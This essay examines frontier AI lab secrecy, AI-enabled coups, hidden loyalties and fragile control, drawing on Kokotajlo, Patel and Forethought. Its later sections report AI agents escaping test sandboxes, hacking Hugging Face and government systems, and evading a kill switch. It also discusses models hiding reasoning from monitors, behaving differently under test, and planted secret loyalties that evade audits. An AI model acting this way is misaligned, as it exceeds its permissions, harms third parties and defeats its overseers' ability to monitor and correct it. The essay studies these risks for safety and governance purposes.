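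His first concern is the quality of the decisions. The few dozen people checking the system would face questions with no agreed answer. Should it always obey the company, or should it alert the government if the company's leaders turn corrupt? If it behaves well, is it trustworthy or only pretending? Should they redesign it if that might make its thoughts easier to read but would delay the project by months? Kokotajlo compares this with the Manhattan Project, where physicists calculated whether the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere. He expects an AGI project to face similar arguments with fewer calculations and more speculation.

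Developers can find and fix a flaw that doesn't make an AI resist correction. But if a flaw leads the AI to stop people from noticing it, and the AI is more capable than they are, a single failure could be catastrophic. Thousands of outside scientists might find flaws that a small, hurried team with a stake in the answer would miss.

Kokotajlo also argues that secrecy keeps the wrong people uninformed. Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did, and Kokotajlo expects China's government to learn of an AGI project through spying and hacking while the American public doesn't. The White House would probably know, because a lab's leaders would have good reason to tell the president early. A president who is already in on the secret is more likely to see a whistleblower as a traitor.

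His worry that well-meaning leaders would be tempted to abuse their power applies even if the AI does exactly what its makers want.

He used to think openness was the greater danger, because announcing a milestone would make rivals race harder, and the winner might be whoever cut corners on safety or was most willing to seize power. He changed his mind because he came to believe rivals would race about as hard as they could anyway, so secrecy would do little to slow them. He also decided that he had been treating openness as a single scale, from published weights to total secrecy, and had overlooked the compromise he now favours. He says he isn't confident in any of this.

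Kokotajlo has been partly right so far. Labs have kept stronger models in reserve and used them for research, but OpenAI and Anthropic have also published figures on automation and opened some of their work to METR, which is more disclosure than his scenario allowed for. The weakest step in his argument is the claim that rivals are already working as fast as they can. Charnock and colleagues think some disclosures could intensify competition, and Anthropic gave the same reason for its redactions. Kokotajlo can answer that rivals gain little from learning that Anthropic's research has doubled in speed unless they also learn how. That distinction is sound but hard to apply. METR found some of the redacted material difficult even to describe without revealing it.

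### Why a leading lab might stop releasing its best models

The leaders in Kokotajlo's account keep quiet mainly out of fear. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, thinks ordinary commercial incentives could produce much the same result. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026), he argues that the leading lab will face rising costs and falling returns from releasing its best model.

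Releasing a model takes a lot of work that does nothing for research. A lab has to build safeguards and user interfaces, arrange secure hosting with cloud companies, and deal with lawyers and the press. It also has to train the model in skills that customers want but researchers don't need, such as designing PowerPoint slides. A lab racing towards recursive self-improvement would rather spend that time on the next model. Releases may also cause political trouble. Patel thinks AI could start automating some office jobs from end to end within a year or two. If each release then threatens another group of workers, a lab might expect the government to step in, whereas private research wouldn't provoke that response.

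As for the benefits, Patel expects that reaching superintelligence first would earn a lab far more than selling slightly more access to today's models. In a passage quoted in *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026), he cites a leaked letter from the investment fund Situational Awareness. The fund estimates that Anthropic itself now accounts for about a third of all Claude usage, up from less than a tenth in the first half of the year, and that over 70% of the company's computing power goes to training, experiments and its own use of Claude. These are an investor's estimates, so they shouldn't carry too much weight.

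For now, labs have strong reasons to keep releasing models. They need revenue from customers to pay for their chips, and those customers could leave if a rival released something better. Anthropic has also become a publicly traded company, and its shareholders might ask why it wasn't selling its best product. Patel's claim that the delay will lengthen is still only a prediction. But the reasons to release would weaken if one lab got far ahead, since its second-best model might still be the best on the market. Labs could also earn money from a model without releasing it. Mills reports that some people favour keeping the strongest models inside the companies and selling access through products for fields such as science and mathematics.

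### How a fixed delay becomes a larger gap

Patel also points out that the capability gap can grow even if the delay stays the same. Suppose capability doubles every *d* months and the public gets each model *g* months after the lab does. During the delay the lab's capability doubles *g*/*d* times, so its best model is 2^(*g*/*d*) times as capable as the public's. The table shows this ratio for delays of three and nine months, the two ends of Kokotajlo's guess.

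| Capability doubles every | Gap after a 3-month delay | Gap after a 9-month delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 months | 1.4 times | 2.8 times |
| 4 months | 1.7 times | 4.8 times |
| 3 months | 2 times | 8 times |
| 1 month | 8 times | 512 times |

Pistillo and colleagues estimate that AI capability currently doubles about every four months. At that rate, a three-month delay in release leaves the public with a model a little over half as capable as the lab's.

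The formula assumes that capability doubles at a steady rate and that the public model is exactly as good as the internal one was *g* months earlier. It also assumes a measure on which "twice as capable" is meaningful, such as the length of task a model can complete, and many measures aren't like that. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, used a METR chart to compare Anthropic's internal and public models from late February to late September 2026, and found an average gap of about 5 points on an index of benchmark results. Converting those points into a multiple requires further assumptions. They probably understate the gap, because the chart dates each internal model from when most employees could use it, and a smaller group may have had it earlier.

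Doubling times also depend heavily on the kind of work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared projections from benchmarks with OpenAI's data on its own research. For tasks that the AI completes 80% of the time, the projected lengths were 33 times the ones OpenAI observed, and the observed lengths were growing far more slowly. For messy real work, *d* may therefore be much longer than four months and the gap smaller. Differences in computing power would widen the gap, however. Peter Wildeford, an AI forecaster whom Mowshowitz quotes, estimates that labs run their models with something like 10,000 times more computing power than ordinary users can, so insiders would get more done even with the same model. The bottom row of the table is best read as a warning about what happens if research speeds up sharply, since nothing measured so far comes close to it.

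### Whether a model can be too dangerous for the public and safe for research

A lab can have good reasons not to release a model. Users may jailbreak it by finding a prompt that gets past its safeguards, and a determined user can keep trying until one works. If the model can help make a biological weapon, even one successful jailbreak may be an unacceptable risk. Running the model on outside companies' computers also gives thieves more places to attack. A foreign rival could use a released model to speed up its own research.

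Some critics doubt that labs are sincere when they withhold a model for safety. Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, complains that Anthropic first presented Mythos as too dangerous to release, then added some guardrails and sold it to anyone who would pay. He compares this to OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 in 2019. But Anthropic may have used the delay to build safeguards. Outsiders would need to know how well the safeguards work to judge which explanation is right.

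Patel accepts that labs should take time to build safeguards, and would even let public models refuse to help with frontier AI research. But he proposes a rule against using a model to build its successor while the public can't have it. He argues that a lab that can't trust a model with the public certainly can't trust it in the data centre where it makes the next one, and compares this to leaving a pit bull at home with the baby because it is too dangerous for the park.

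He also claims that the problems a lab must solve before releasing a model are a subset of those it must solve before letting the model build its successor. Taken literally, this is wrong. A model that faithfully does whatever its user asks would be dangerous in public, because some users want to kill people, but it could be quite safe in the hands of a small, vetted research team. Such a team can use a model that wouldn't withstand repeated jailbreak attempts by terrorists. The lab still needs to know that the model won't sabotage experiments or corrupt the training data, and a filter for questions about pathogens doesn't help establish that.

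Patel's argument is much stronger when the lab is worried about losing control of a model. A model that deceives its monitors is at least as dangerous inside the lab, where it may have access to training code and security systems, and where its flaws could pass to more capable successors. Internal use can also hurt outsiders, as it did in the Hugging Face hack. We also can't assume that labs guard their internal models more closely than their public ones. AI researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning told Fortune that in many cases "internal safeguards have not been deployed" (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). The employees in Mills's report were worried about this kind of failure, with models that hid their reasoning and resisted containment. If they are right, keeping those models inside the lab is a poor way to address the danger.

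A lab might call a model "too dangerous to release" because people would misuse it or because the lab can't control it. Keeping the model for internal use avoids most of the danger only in the first case. The lab could say which reason applies without revealing anything that would help a rival.

AdamYedidia agrees with most of Patel's essay but doubts that a trouble-free public release would prove a model safe to use for AI research inside a lab. Customers don't give a model the access to training systems that it has inside a lab, and models increasingly recognise tests and change their behaviour. If the public version refused to do frontier AI research, as Patel would allow, customers would never see it do the work that worries him most.

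## How exclusive access to advanced AI could become power

Having a far better model than anyone else's doesn't automatically give a lab power over other people, because its leaders, like presidents and generals, still need people to carry out their orders. Soldiers can refuse to march, officials can refuse to enforce the rules, and everyone else can stop turning up for work.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this check. Forethought is a research institute that studies AI strategy. They define an AI-enabled coup as an illegitimate seizure of power by one person or a small group relying on AI instead of human supporters. The systems they have in mind would beat the best human experts at strategy, hacking, persuasion and weapons design, and could control robots well enough to replace soldiers. These abilities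 were far beyond the AI of April 2025, and much of this is still a forecast.

### Why seizing power has taken so many people

More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but mature democracies have rarely seen even an attempt. Soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to be loyal too. That expectation matters as much as the loyalty. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an AXRP podcast interview, Davidson draws on a book about military coups by Naunihal Singh, who argues that soldiers mostly want to avoid killing each other, so they go along with whichever side they expect to win. A plotter therefore can't start a coup without convincing some soldiers that others will join.

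Winning over the army isn't always enough either. Davidson mentions a coup in Ghana after which discontent spread so widely that the military handed power back to a more democratic government. Leaders who instead gradually remove the checks on their power, as in Venezuela, need officials and supporters to go along with each step, so they have to keep finding justifications those people can accept.

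Davidson makes an economic version of the argument to 80,000 Hours. He says industrialisation helped democracy because countries did better with well-educated, free populations, and that AI could reverse this by making citizens less important to a country's competitiveness. Plenty of industrial countries have still been dictatorships, but even dictators have needed workers, who can strike.

### An AI workforce loyal to an institution's leaders

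People who can refuse orders are a check on a leader's power, and replacing them with AI is one way to remove it. This requires AI that can do their jobs, an institution that adopts it widely, and a leader with enough authority to decide whom the AI obeys. The AI would then carry out orders that the people it replaced would have refused.

All of this could start without anyone plotting it. Forethought imagines an army buying robot soldiers while tension with a rival power rises. The head of state, who is also commander-in-chief, wants the robots to obey his orders. The developers train them to obey both him and the law, but in the rush nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict. In a second example, a lab builds AI engineers that will do anything legal, because management thinks further ethical limits would hurt productivity. Those engineers would then be willing to give the next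 model a hidden loyalty to the chief executive if that were legal, and it might well be.

Existing military AI follows instructions, and human operators are responsible for checking that those instructions are lawful. If an army removes the operators without changing the AI's design, nobody checks whether the instructions are lawful. A coup wouldn't need the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stood aside.

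Forethought proposes training AI systems to follow the law and spreading control over military AI among several officials, so that no one person commands enough of it to take over. But the law is often unclear in the crises where this matters. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, also pointed out that obedience to the law can go too far, since the United States itself began by breaking away illegally. Davidson agreed that a naive version of the rule might lock in too much, and suggested that an AI could predict how Supreme Court judges would rule if they were being reasonable. Whatever the rule, a government that automates its army will have decided in advance, perhaps without noticing, whom the army backs in a constitutional crisis.

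### Hidden loyalties

An AI system could also appear to serve an institution while secretly working for someone else. Forethought thinks the most likely beneficiary is an executive at a leading lab. Heads of state have less need for secrecy because they can demand obedience openly, but a company can't openly sell software to an army if that software obeys the company's boss.

Someone who controls training when AI does most of the research and few people are watching could make a model loyal to them. That model could then help make its successors loyal to the same person, and governments and armies would eventually buy those successors, believing them to be neutral.

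Researchers have demonstrated a limited version of the problem in the laboratory. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes the first research models deliberately built with narrow secret loyalties and reports that audits examining a model only from the outside can miss them. This is not evidence that an AI lab has built a secret loyalty into a product.

Davidson told AXRP that such a plot would currently be very hard to get away with. Models behave erratically, staff and customers test them in ways the plotter can't foresee, and a new test might expose the secret years later. An army would also use hundreds of specialised AI systems, and contractors and military security staff would review them. Davidson doesn't know whether a lab's model could help design all these systems and keep control of them, and thinks it might be impossible.

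To make it harder still, Forethought wants independent auditors to examine a model's internals, its training data and the code behind it. It wants labs to log and review internal use, adopt security measures that apply to senior executives, and have their models refuse to help with inserting loyalties. It also wants armies to develop their systems with AI from more than one lab. The audits are the weak point, because an outside auditor may have worse AI than the lab it is checking.

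### Exclusive access to decisive capabilities

If everyone had equally good AI, people could use it to stop each other from seizing power. Forethought fears that only a few people will have the best AI. The number of frontier projects may shrink as costs rise and as the first lab to automate its research gains a lead over the others. The number of people with full access inside each project may shrink too. Employees can now use "helpful-only" models, which have few safety guardrails. As models become more dangerous, a lab has good reason to cut that access. But its chief executive could demand an exemption, and by then AI may have replaced many of the researchers who needed access for their work.

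People with exclusive access to advanced AI would have an extraordinary advantage. Forethought estimates that by 2030 a lab could afford to run millions or even billions of copies of an AI as efficient as the human brain, working around the clock. The copies could look for legal loopholes, plan political campaigns or break into computer systems. They would also be more capable than the AI available to everyone else, which would add to the advantage.

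Someone with exclusive access to advanced AI would still have to turn it into control over people or weapons. When Filan asked whether exclusive access would be enough for a head of state to stage a coup, Davidson said it was "a lot less clear". The most obvious use of that access would be to get advice on how to put loyal AI into the army and the government. Skipping that step would require AI that could rapidly build a new military force, which depends on what he called the more "sci-fi-esque" claims about superintelligence. So good safeguards in armies and governments could block most of this route to power even if a lab kept its best model to itself.

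Forethought also wants labs to disclose what their models can do and how they use their computing power, and to share capabilities with several independent groups. Sharing is in tension with the labs' case for keeping dangerous models private. The proposed compromise is to let many people inside the lab, its auditors, and both the executive and the legislature use models that are too risky for the public. Labs could also stop keeping helpful-only models, and instead make one when a safety test needs it and delete it afterwards.

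### Whether the safeguards would outlast a determined leader

A chief executive who can introduce these safeguards can probably also remove some of them. Forethought concedes this but expects the safeguards to help anyway. Changing some of them, such as the terms of a contract between a lab and a government, would require another party's consent. Removing others, such as disclosure rules, would annoy powerful people who benefit from them. And many people who would take power if it were easy wouldn't work hard for it, so removing the easy opportunities could prevent most attempts.

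That last point is persuasive, and it fits Kokotajlo's worry about temptation. Forethought's other hope is weaker. Forethought argues that because nobody knows who will be in a position to seize power, even powerful leaders should want protection against someone doing so. But the American president and the heads of the leading labs already know they are better placed to seize power than almost anyone.

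Fear of someone else's coup might increase the danger if leaders respond by putting their own allies in charge of the labs. This would be a mistake for most leaders, since only one small group can win and allies can fall out, as OpenAI's founders did. A broad agreement to prevent coups is the better choice, provided that leaders judge their own chances realistically.

### Dependence on a few suppliers

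A company can gain a lot of power without breaking any law. Frontier AI has features of a natural monopoly because it is expensive to develop but cheap to provide to each additional customer. According to Forethought, a lab with a large enough lead could extend it by buying more chips or lobbying for restrictions on its competitors. If much of the economy came to run on its models, the lab could raise prices or threaten to cut off access, and few customers could risk refusing its terms.

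Governments could become dependent on AI companies as well. Governments that rely on oil or mineral revenue are often less accountable, because they don't need to tax the population. Forethought thinks that revenue from AI companies could have the same effect. A government that drew most of its income from two or three companies would also hesitate to upset them.

Power from exclusive access to advanced AI remains a forecast while several labs compete for customers. Davidson told the AXRP podcast that competition between American companies should keep AI cheaper for the rest of the world, but that a dictator who controlled all of those companies could make them charge extortionate prices.

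### Bargaining with governments

In the clearest contest so far between a lab and a government, the government has fared fairly well. In February 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in a dispute over how the military could use its models. Amodei refused to drop his objections to mass surveillance and autonomous armed drones. In August, a Californian judge ruled that the Pentagon's action was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). But in September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different rule, so the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar it from defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

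The majority thought that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing work that the Pentagon considered authorised. This complicates Forethought's proposals for developers to build refusals into their models and write limits into government contracts. The Pentagon could drop Anthropic and tell its contractors to do without it, with no need to rewrite any terms of service. Yet the Pentagon's fear deserves some sympathy, because a developer that can build a lawful refusal into an army's AI could also build in something worse.

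Trump was much gentler with the industry as a whole. On 29 September he and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Companies with less bargaining power might have faced binding rules, though the administration has staked its economic programme on AI and may not have wanted to impose any.

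### Deciding who gets a capability first

A lab also controls the order in which others receive a new capability. An organisation with early access to a model as good at hacking as OpenAI's Astra can repair its own security flaws, while attackers may find the flaws of organisations further down the list before they are fixed. Having an order is sensible, because Forethought wants powerful hacking abilities to go towards securing labs, governments and essential infrastructure before wider release. But whoever sets the order can also use it to reward friends and delay access for critics.

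The same choice arises between countries. Filan suggested to Davidson that labs could refuse to sell to countries at high risk of an AI-enabled coup. Davidson thought labs might instead sell those countries versions with guardrails against centralising power. He expected either policy only to delay the problem, since China could eventually supply other autocracies. Such a policy might do some good in the meantime, but it would also leave a few American executives deciding which foreign governments get the best AI.

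### Money in the 2026 midterms

Political spending is the easiest of these routes to measure. In the United States, much of it goes through super PACs, campaign groups that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give the money to candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

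Most of the money came from two rival networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are also among its biggest donors. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, July 2026) described the aim of such spending as blocking state AI rules and punishing lawmakers who push them. The other network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

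The table shows some of the largest bets and how they turned out. The figures for Meta and Brockman are from *Zuckerberg's $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (Anastasakos, 2026), and the rest are from Stan's November article.

| Race or donor | Money | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alex Bores, Democratic primary, New York's 12th District | Over $8.1 million against him from Leading the Future, about $15 million for him from Public First | Lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety |
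| Darline Graham, Republican, Senate race in South Carolina | $4.8 million for her from groups linked to Leading the Future | Lost |
| Meta | $65 million to four super PACs | Got $25 million back before the election |
| Greg Brockman | A planned $25 million for Leading the Future | Reportedly cancelled |

The AI industry's political spending brought a poor return. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports, based on federal records, that the two networks put $50.7 million into the primaries but that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending went to contested races in the general election. Public anger over data centres had made the industry's support a liability. Graham's opponent called her "Data Center Darline", and on election day voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

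The defeats don't prove that the money was useless, though. Pro-AI groups had spent $18.5 million on Republicans and $11 million on Democrats by late October, according to *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026). Democrats then won control of Congress, as *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reported, so many of those Republicans might have lost anyway. Leading the Future spent most of its general election money on safe seats, where it could hardly change the result but could earn some goodwill from the winner. Other lawmakers may also have noticed what happened to Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, even though more AI money was spent supporting him than opposing him.

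The elections show that a large budget couldn't overcome strong public opposition. They also show that the AI industry funds much of the campaign over AI regulation, on both sides. Amodei gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to a nonprofit associated with Public First, on the condition that none of the money went towards elections.

### Rival labs might keep each other in check

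Arms manufacturers have long supplied armies, and Davidson told AXRP that he knows of none that used its weapons to stage a coup. One reason is that soldiers operate the weapons. Another is that armies buy from several companies, which would have to collude. Autonomous weapons would not need soldiers to operate them, but competition between labs could still prevent any one company from acting alone.

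Davidson thinks even two independent labs would provide much of the benefit. Each could inspect the other's models for hidden loyalties. An army could let one lab's system control a robot and let the other's shut it down. Staff who move between companies also make it harder for one lab to keep a big secret or get far ahead.

Competition among three leading labs is a serious objection to any forecast of a coup by a company in the near future. But the objection depends on the labs staying close, and a small lead could grow quickly once AI does most of the research. Labs also can't inspect each other's models unless someone gives them access. Rivalry is less helpful against a head of state, who can buy from another lab if one refuses. Davidson thinks several competing companies might be in quite a weak position to refuse a government's demand for AI without guardrails.

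### States have the courts and the army

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon suggests that a lab can't simply defy a powerful state. A lab attempting a coup would have to plot in secret, whereas a president could claim at every step to be exercising legitimate authority. Davidson therefore thinks a company coup faces a much higher technical hurdle than a presidential one.

But a strong state offers no protection against the people who run it. Forethought lists heads of state and military officials alongside lab executives as the most likely plotters. Davidson is most worried about countries such as China and Russia, whose leaders already have most of the power they would need. In the United States, courts can still rule against the government, as one did in August. But court orders work only because officials and, ultimately, soldiers carry them out, and loyal AI would replace these people.

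### Staff can report wrongdoing

Davidson agrees that if a lab told its employees about a planned coup, the news would soon leak. The risk of a leak is a good protection today, when labs still rely on people to direct their research. Automation weakens this protection because each researcher a lab replaces leaves one fewer potential witness. The remaining staff also can't report what they never see, and Anthropic's staff already read only a tiny fraction of their agents' transcripts.

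### Loss of control might be the likelier disaster

Many researchers worry more about AI takeover, in which AI systems seize power for themselves. Davidson puts the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, and the chance of AI takeover at about the same, but he calls the first figure "very made up". The period is the next 30 years, according to Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*.

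He considers some of the steps fairly likely, such as a handful of companies developing superintelligence and their leaders using it to gain more influence. As an example, he says Musk has altered Grok's prompts to make it promote political views Musk likes. It seems less likely to him that a leader would do something truly egregious, or that it would work. If each of these two steps has a 40% chance, the chance of both is 16%, and some doubt about the earlier steps lowers that towards 10%. These estimates are too rough to show which danger is greater, and he was unsure whether to add the company and government routes together, which would raise the figure again.

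Filan suggested that the risk of an AI takeover might deter people from using AI to seize power. A leader who can build an AI with a hidden loyalty ought to worry that it is also hiding aims of its own. He argued that lab chiefs already have comfortable lives, so even a one in twenty chance of causing an AI takeover should put them off. Davidson replied that a lab might have tests good enough to reassure its leader, and that labs may release powerful models despite such risks. But he conceded a point he hadn't considered before, that a plotter would need to spread his AI through the army faster than his rivals spread theirs, and anyone who feared losing control of it would hesitate.

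Better alignment research wouldn't remove the danger of a coup, because one of its aims is to make AI reliably do what people want, and a would-be dictator needs that too.

Some people go further and ask whether a human takeover might be less bad than an AI takeover. Suppose a dictator would destroy a tenth of the future's value and an AI takeover would destroy all of it. A coup that was certain to prevent an AI takeover would then look worthwhile to anyone who put the chance of AI takeover above 10%.

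A human coup would be a very unreliable way to prevent an AI takeover. The plotter has to trust AI with the seizure of power, and can't use many humans to supervise it because most of them would oppose the coup. An AI with its own aims would have an ideal opportunity to take power for itself. If it hands power to the plotter anyway, its developers had probably made it fairly trustworthy, so an AI takeover was already unlikely. In most cases where a coup succeeded, therefore, nobody would have taken over without it.

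Davidson accepts that a measure against coups could increase the risk from AI itself, so he wants to judge each measure separately. Most help with both risks. Audits can uncover loyalties that someone planted in a model as well as aims that nobody intended, and monitoring large computing jobs can catch an executive or a model that is scheming. He sees a conflict mainly over whether to merge frontier development into one project. To prevent coups, he prefers to keep several projects and regulate them.

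## When concentrated control is fragile and when it is durable

Davidson wants several frontier projects partly because, if there were a single one, someone plotting to seize power would need to capture only that project. But control over a powerful model can also go wrong without a plot. A lab can change its leader, cut corners to meet a deadline, or trust a safeguard that doesn't work. Thieves can copy the weights, a government can pressure the company, and the AI can stop doing what its makers want. Most of these have already happened on a small scale, and some are much easier to recover from than others.

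### A change of leader or motive

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive. Four of the six directors, among them Ilya Sutskever, made the decision, saying that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. The board appointed an interim chief executive and replaced her two days later. Microsoft, which had invested billions in OpenAI, offered to hire Altman and any staff who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, then signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Within five days Altman had agreed to return, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

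People still disagree about who was right. Those who trusted Altman think the staff rescued the company from a rash board, while those who trusted the board think the company's main safeguard failed the first time it was used. Either way, four people could remove the head of the leading lab, and an investor and the workforce could get him reinstated. Many of those employees stood to gain from a planned share sale that the crisis put at risk.

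A lab's motives can change while its leader stays the same. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop training but kept the same chief executive.

### Pressure to release

*The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) describes a September New York Times report that OpenAI employees warned management months before the Hugging Face incident that the company wasn't monitoring its new models adequately during testing. Managers reportedly told them that the tests had to move quickly to meet the release schedule. The employees named Greg Brockman as the person responsible for day-to-day security decisions.

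OpenAI's own account, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), is compatible with this. It explains that OpenAI had focused its monitoring on internal deployment and the largest reinforcement learning runs, which it considered the riskiest, and hadn't monitored every run in which a model could use tools.

A lab can also resist the pressure. On 28 September OpenAI delayed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI worried about what it might do without permission. Beaumont (2026) noted in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the announcement came the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. The delay is therefore good evidence that a lab will hold a product back under close scrutiny, but weaker evidence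 of what it will do when fewer people are watching.

### Losing control of the AI

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and had reduced their safeguards to measure their full ability. The models got round the controls meant to isolate them by using a previously unknown flaw in a program that stores copies of software packages, Campus Technology reported in *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). They also compromised part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, nobody had told them to target Hugging Face.

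OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It tightened the isolation of its test environments and built monitors that should raise an alert within 30 minutes. If staff can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the work.

These improvements did not stop an agent in a training run from reaching the live internet on 20 September. The agent was practising searches on what should have been a stored, offline copy of the web when it found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that turns web addresses into the numbers computers use, and reached a public chatbot (IANS, *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, 2026). The kill switch also failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI stopped the run, then paused training,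 evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until 1 October.

In November OpenAI described a new system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The output also stops if the system itself fails, which is sensible because a failure is then inconvenient rather than dangerous. OpenAI also has teams of its own models try to break out. EconoTimes noted in *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* that OpenAI didn't claim that nothing could get through.

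In the September case, monitors caught the model while it had only limited access to the internet. But Görgen recounts that OpenAI's agents got into websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission in mid-year without OpenAI noticing. Researchers at Transluce found the intrusions. Another OpenAI agent broke into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system, in June. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, through a public mailbox. According to EconoTimes, California sued the company in November over at least 80 incidents in which agents had escaped their test environments.

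This shows that a lab can hold a model's weights and employ capable security staff and still not know what the model is doing, though none of it was a lasting loss of control.

### The same mistake in several places

In its safety case for the September run, OpenAI assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false. Five reviewers who accepted the safety case's account of the network would all have approved the run, so adding reviewers helps only if at least one of them checks something the others take for granted.

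Separate labs can also make the same mistake. Campus Technology reported that after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic reviewed its own cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude models had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access. Meta disclosed similar incidents, according to eWeek. All three companies had relied on test environments that failed to contain their models. Having several labs did help in one way, since Anthropic reviewed its tests only after a competitor had disclosed its own failure.

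The next shared mistake may concern a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it acts. Monitors read this reasoning for signs of bad intentions. But Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) pointed out that research at Anthropic and elsewhere has found that the reasoning doesn't always reflect what a model is doing. Jakub Pachocki told the magazine that OpenAI knew of the risk and had designed its training to make such concealment less likely. If this monitoring fails, it will probably fail at several labs at about the same time.

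### Theft of the weights

In February 2023, Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its first LLaMA models. Within about a week, someone had posted them on a public internet forum. The leak is little evidence of how well a lab guards its best model, because LLaMA was weak by today's standards and Meta had already shared it with many people. But it does show that theft, unlike most other failures, can't be reversed. A lab can't recover weights that strangers have copied the way a board can reinstate a chief executive or a lab can fix its network.

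Concentration gives some protection against theft, because a model is easier to guard when there are fewer copies and fewer people have access. But it also makes each copy more valuable to steal. A successful theft spreads the model from one holder to many, even though nobody decided that it should spread.

### Pressure from a government

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon tested whether a lab could keep its rules when a state objected. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the chronology from the court's opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January, Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. On 24 February he met Dario Amodei and gave him three days to accept it. Anthropic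 refused on 26 February. Hegseth made a formal determination against the company on 3 March, and three days later his chief information officer ordered the department to remove Anthropic's products from its systems within 180 days.

In August, Judge Rita Lin struck down one of Hegseth's two designations, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop doing any business with it. In September, the appeals court upheld the other designation, citing the danger that an over-restricted model might shut down during an operation.

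On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The petition was apparently still undecided on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the court would probably take the case because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

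So far the pressure hasn't made Anthropic drop the two restrictions. Anthropic says it has lost billions of dollars in business and that its reputation suffered shortly before a planned share sale, Reuters reported. A poorer lab, or a chief executive who cared less about these two uses, might have given in. Some people will think Anthropic should have, because Amodei, unlike the president, is unelected. But whether or not the company's limits are good, they are fragile, because a government that wants different limits on frontier AI has to persuade or frighten only a few executives.

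### Five holders or five signatures

Critics of concentration often say that power should be spread out, which can mean either giving the capability to more people or giving more people a say over one capability. A small calculation shows how differently these two approaches work.

Suppose each holder of a dangerous capability has a 5% chance of misusing it, independently of the others. With five holders, the chance that at least one misuses it is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

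Now suppose there is one capability, and five people must all approve a harmful use before it can happen. If each independently has a 5% chance of wrongly approving, the chance that all five do is 0.05⁵, or about 3 in 10 million. If they always make the same mistakes, the chance is still 5%.

| Who can act | Chance of misuse if people err independently | If they err together |
| --- | --- | --- |
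| One holder | 5% | 5% |
| Any one of five holders | 23% | 5% |
| Any three of five who agree | 0.1% | 5% |
| Five who must all agree | 0.00003% | 5% |

In this model, therefore, spreading a capability and spreading control over it have opposite effects on the risk. OpenAI's rules for its own models do neither, because its chief executive can decide without the committee that advises him.

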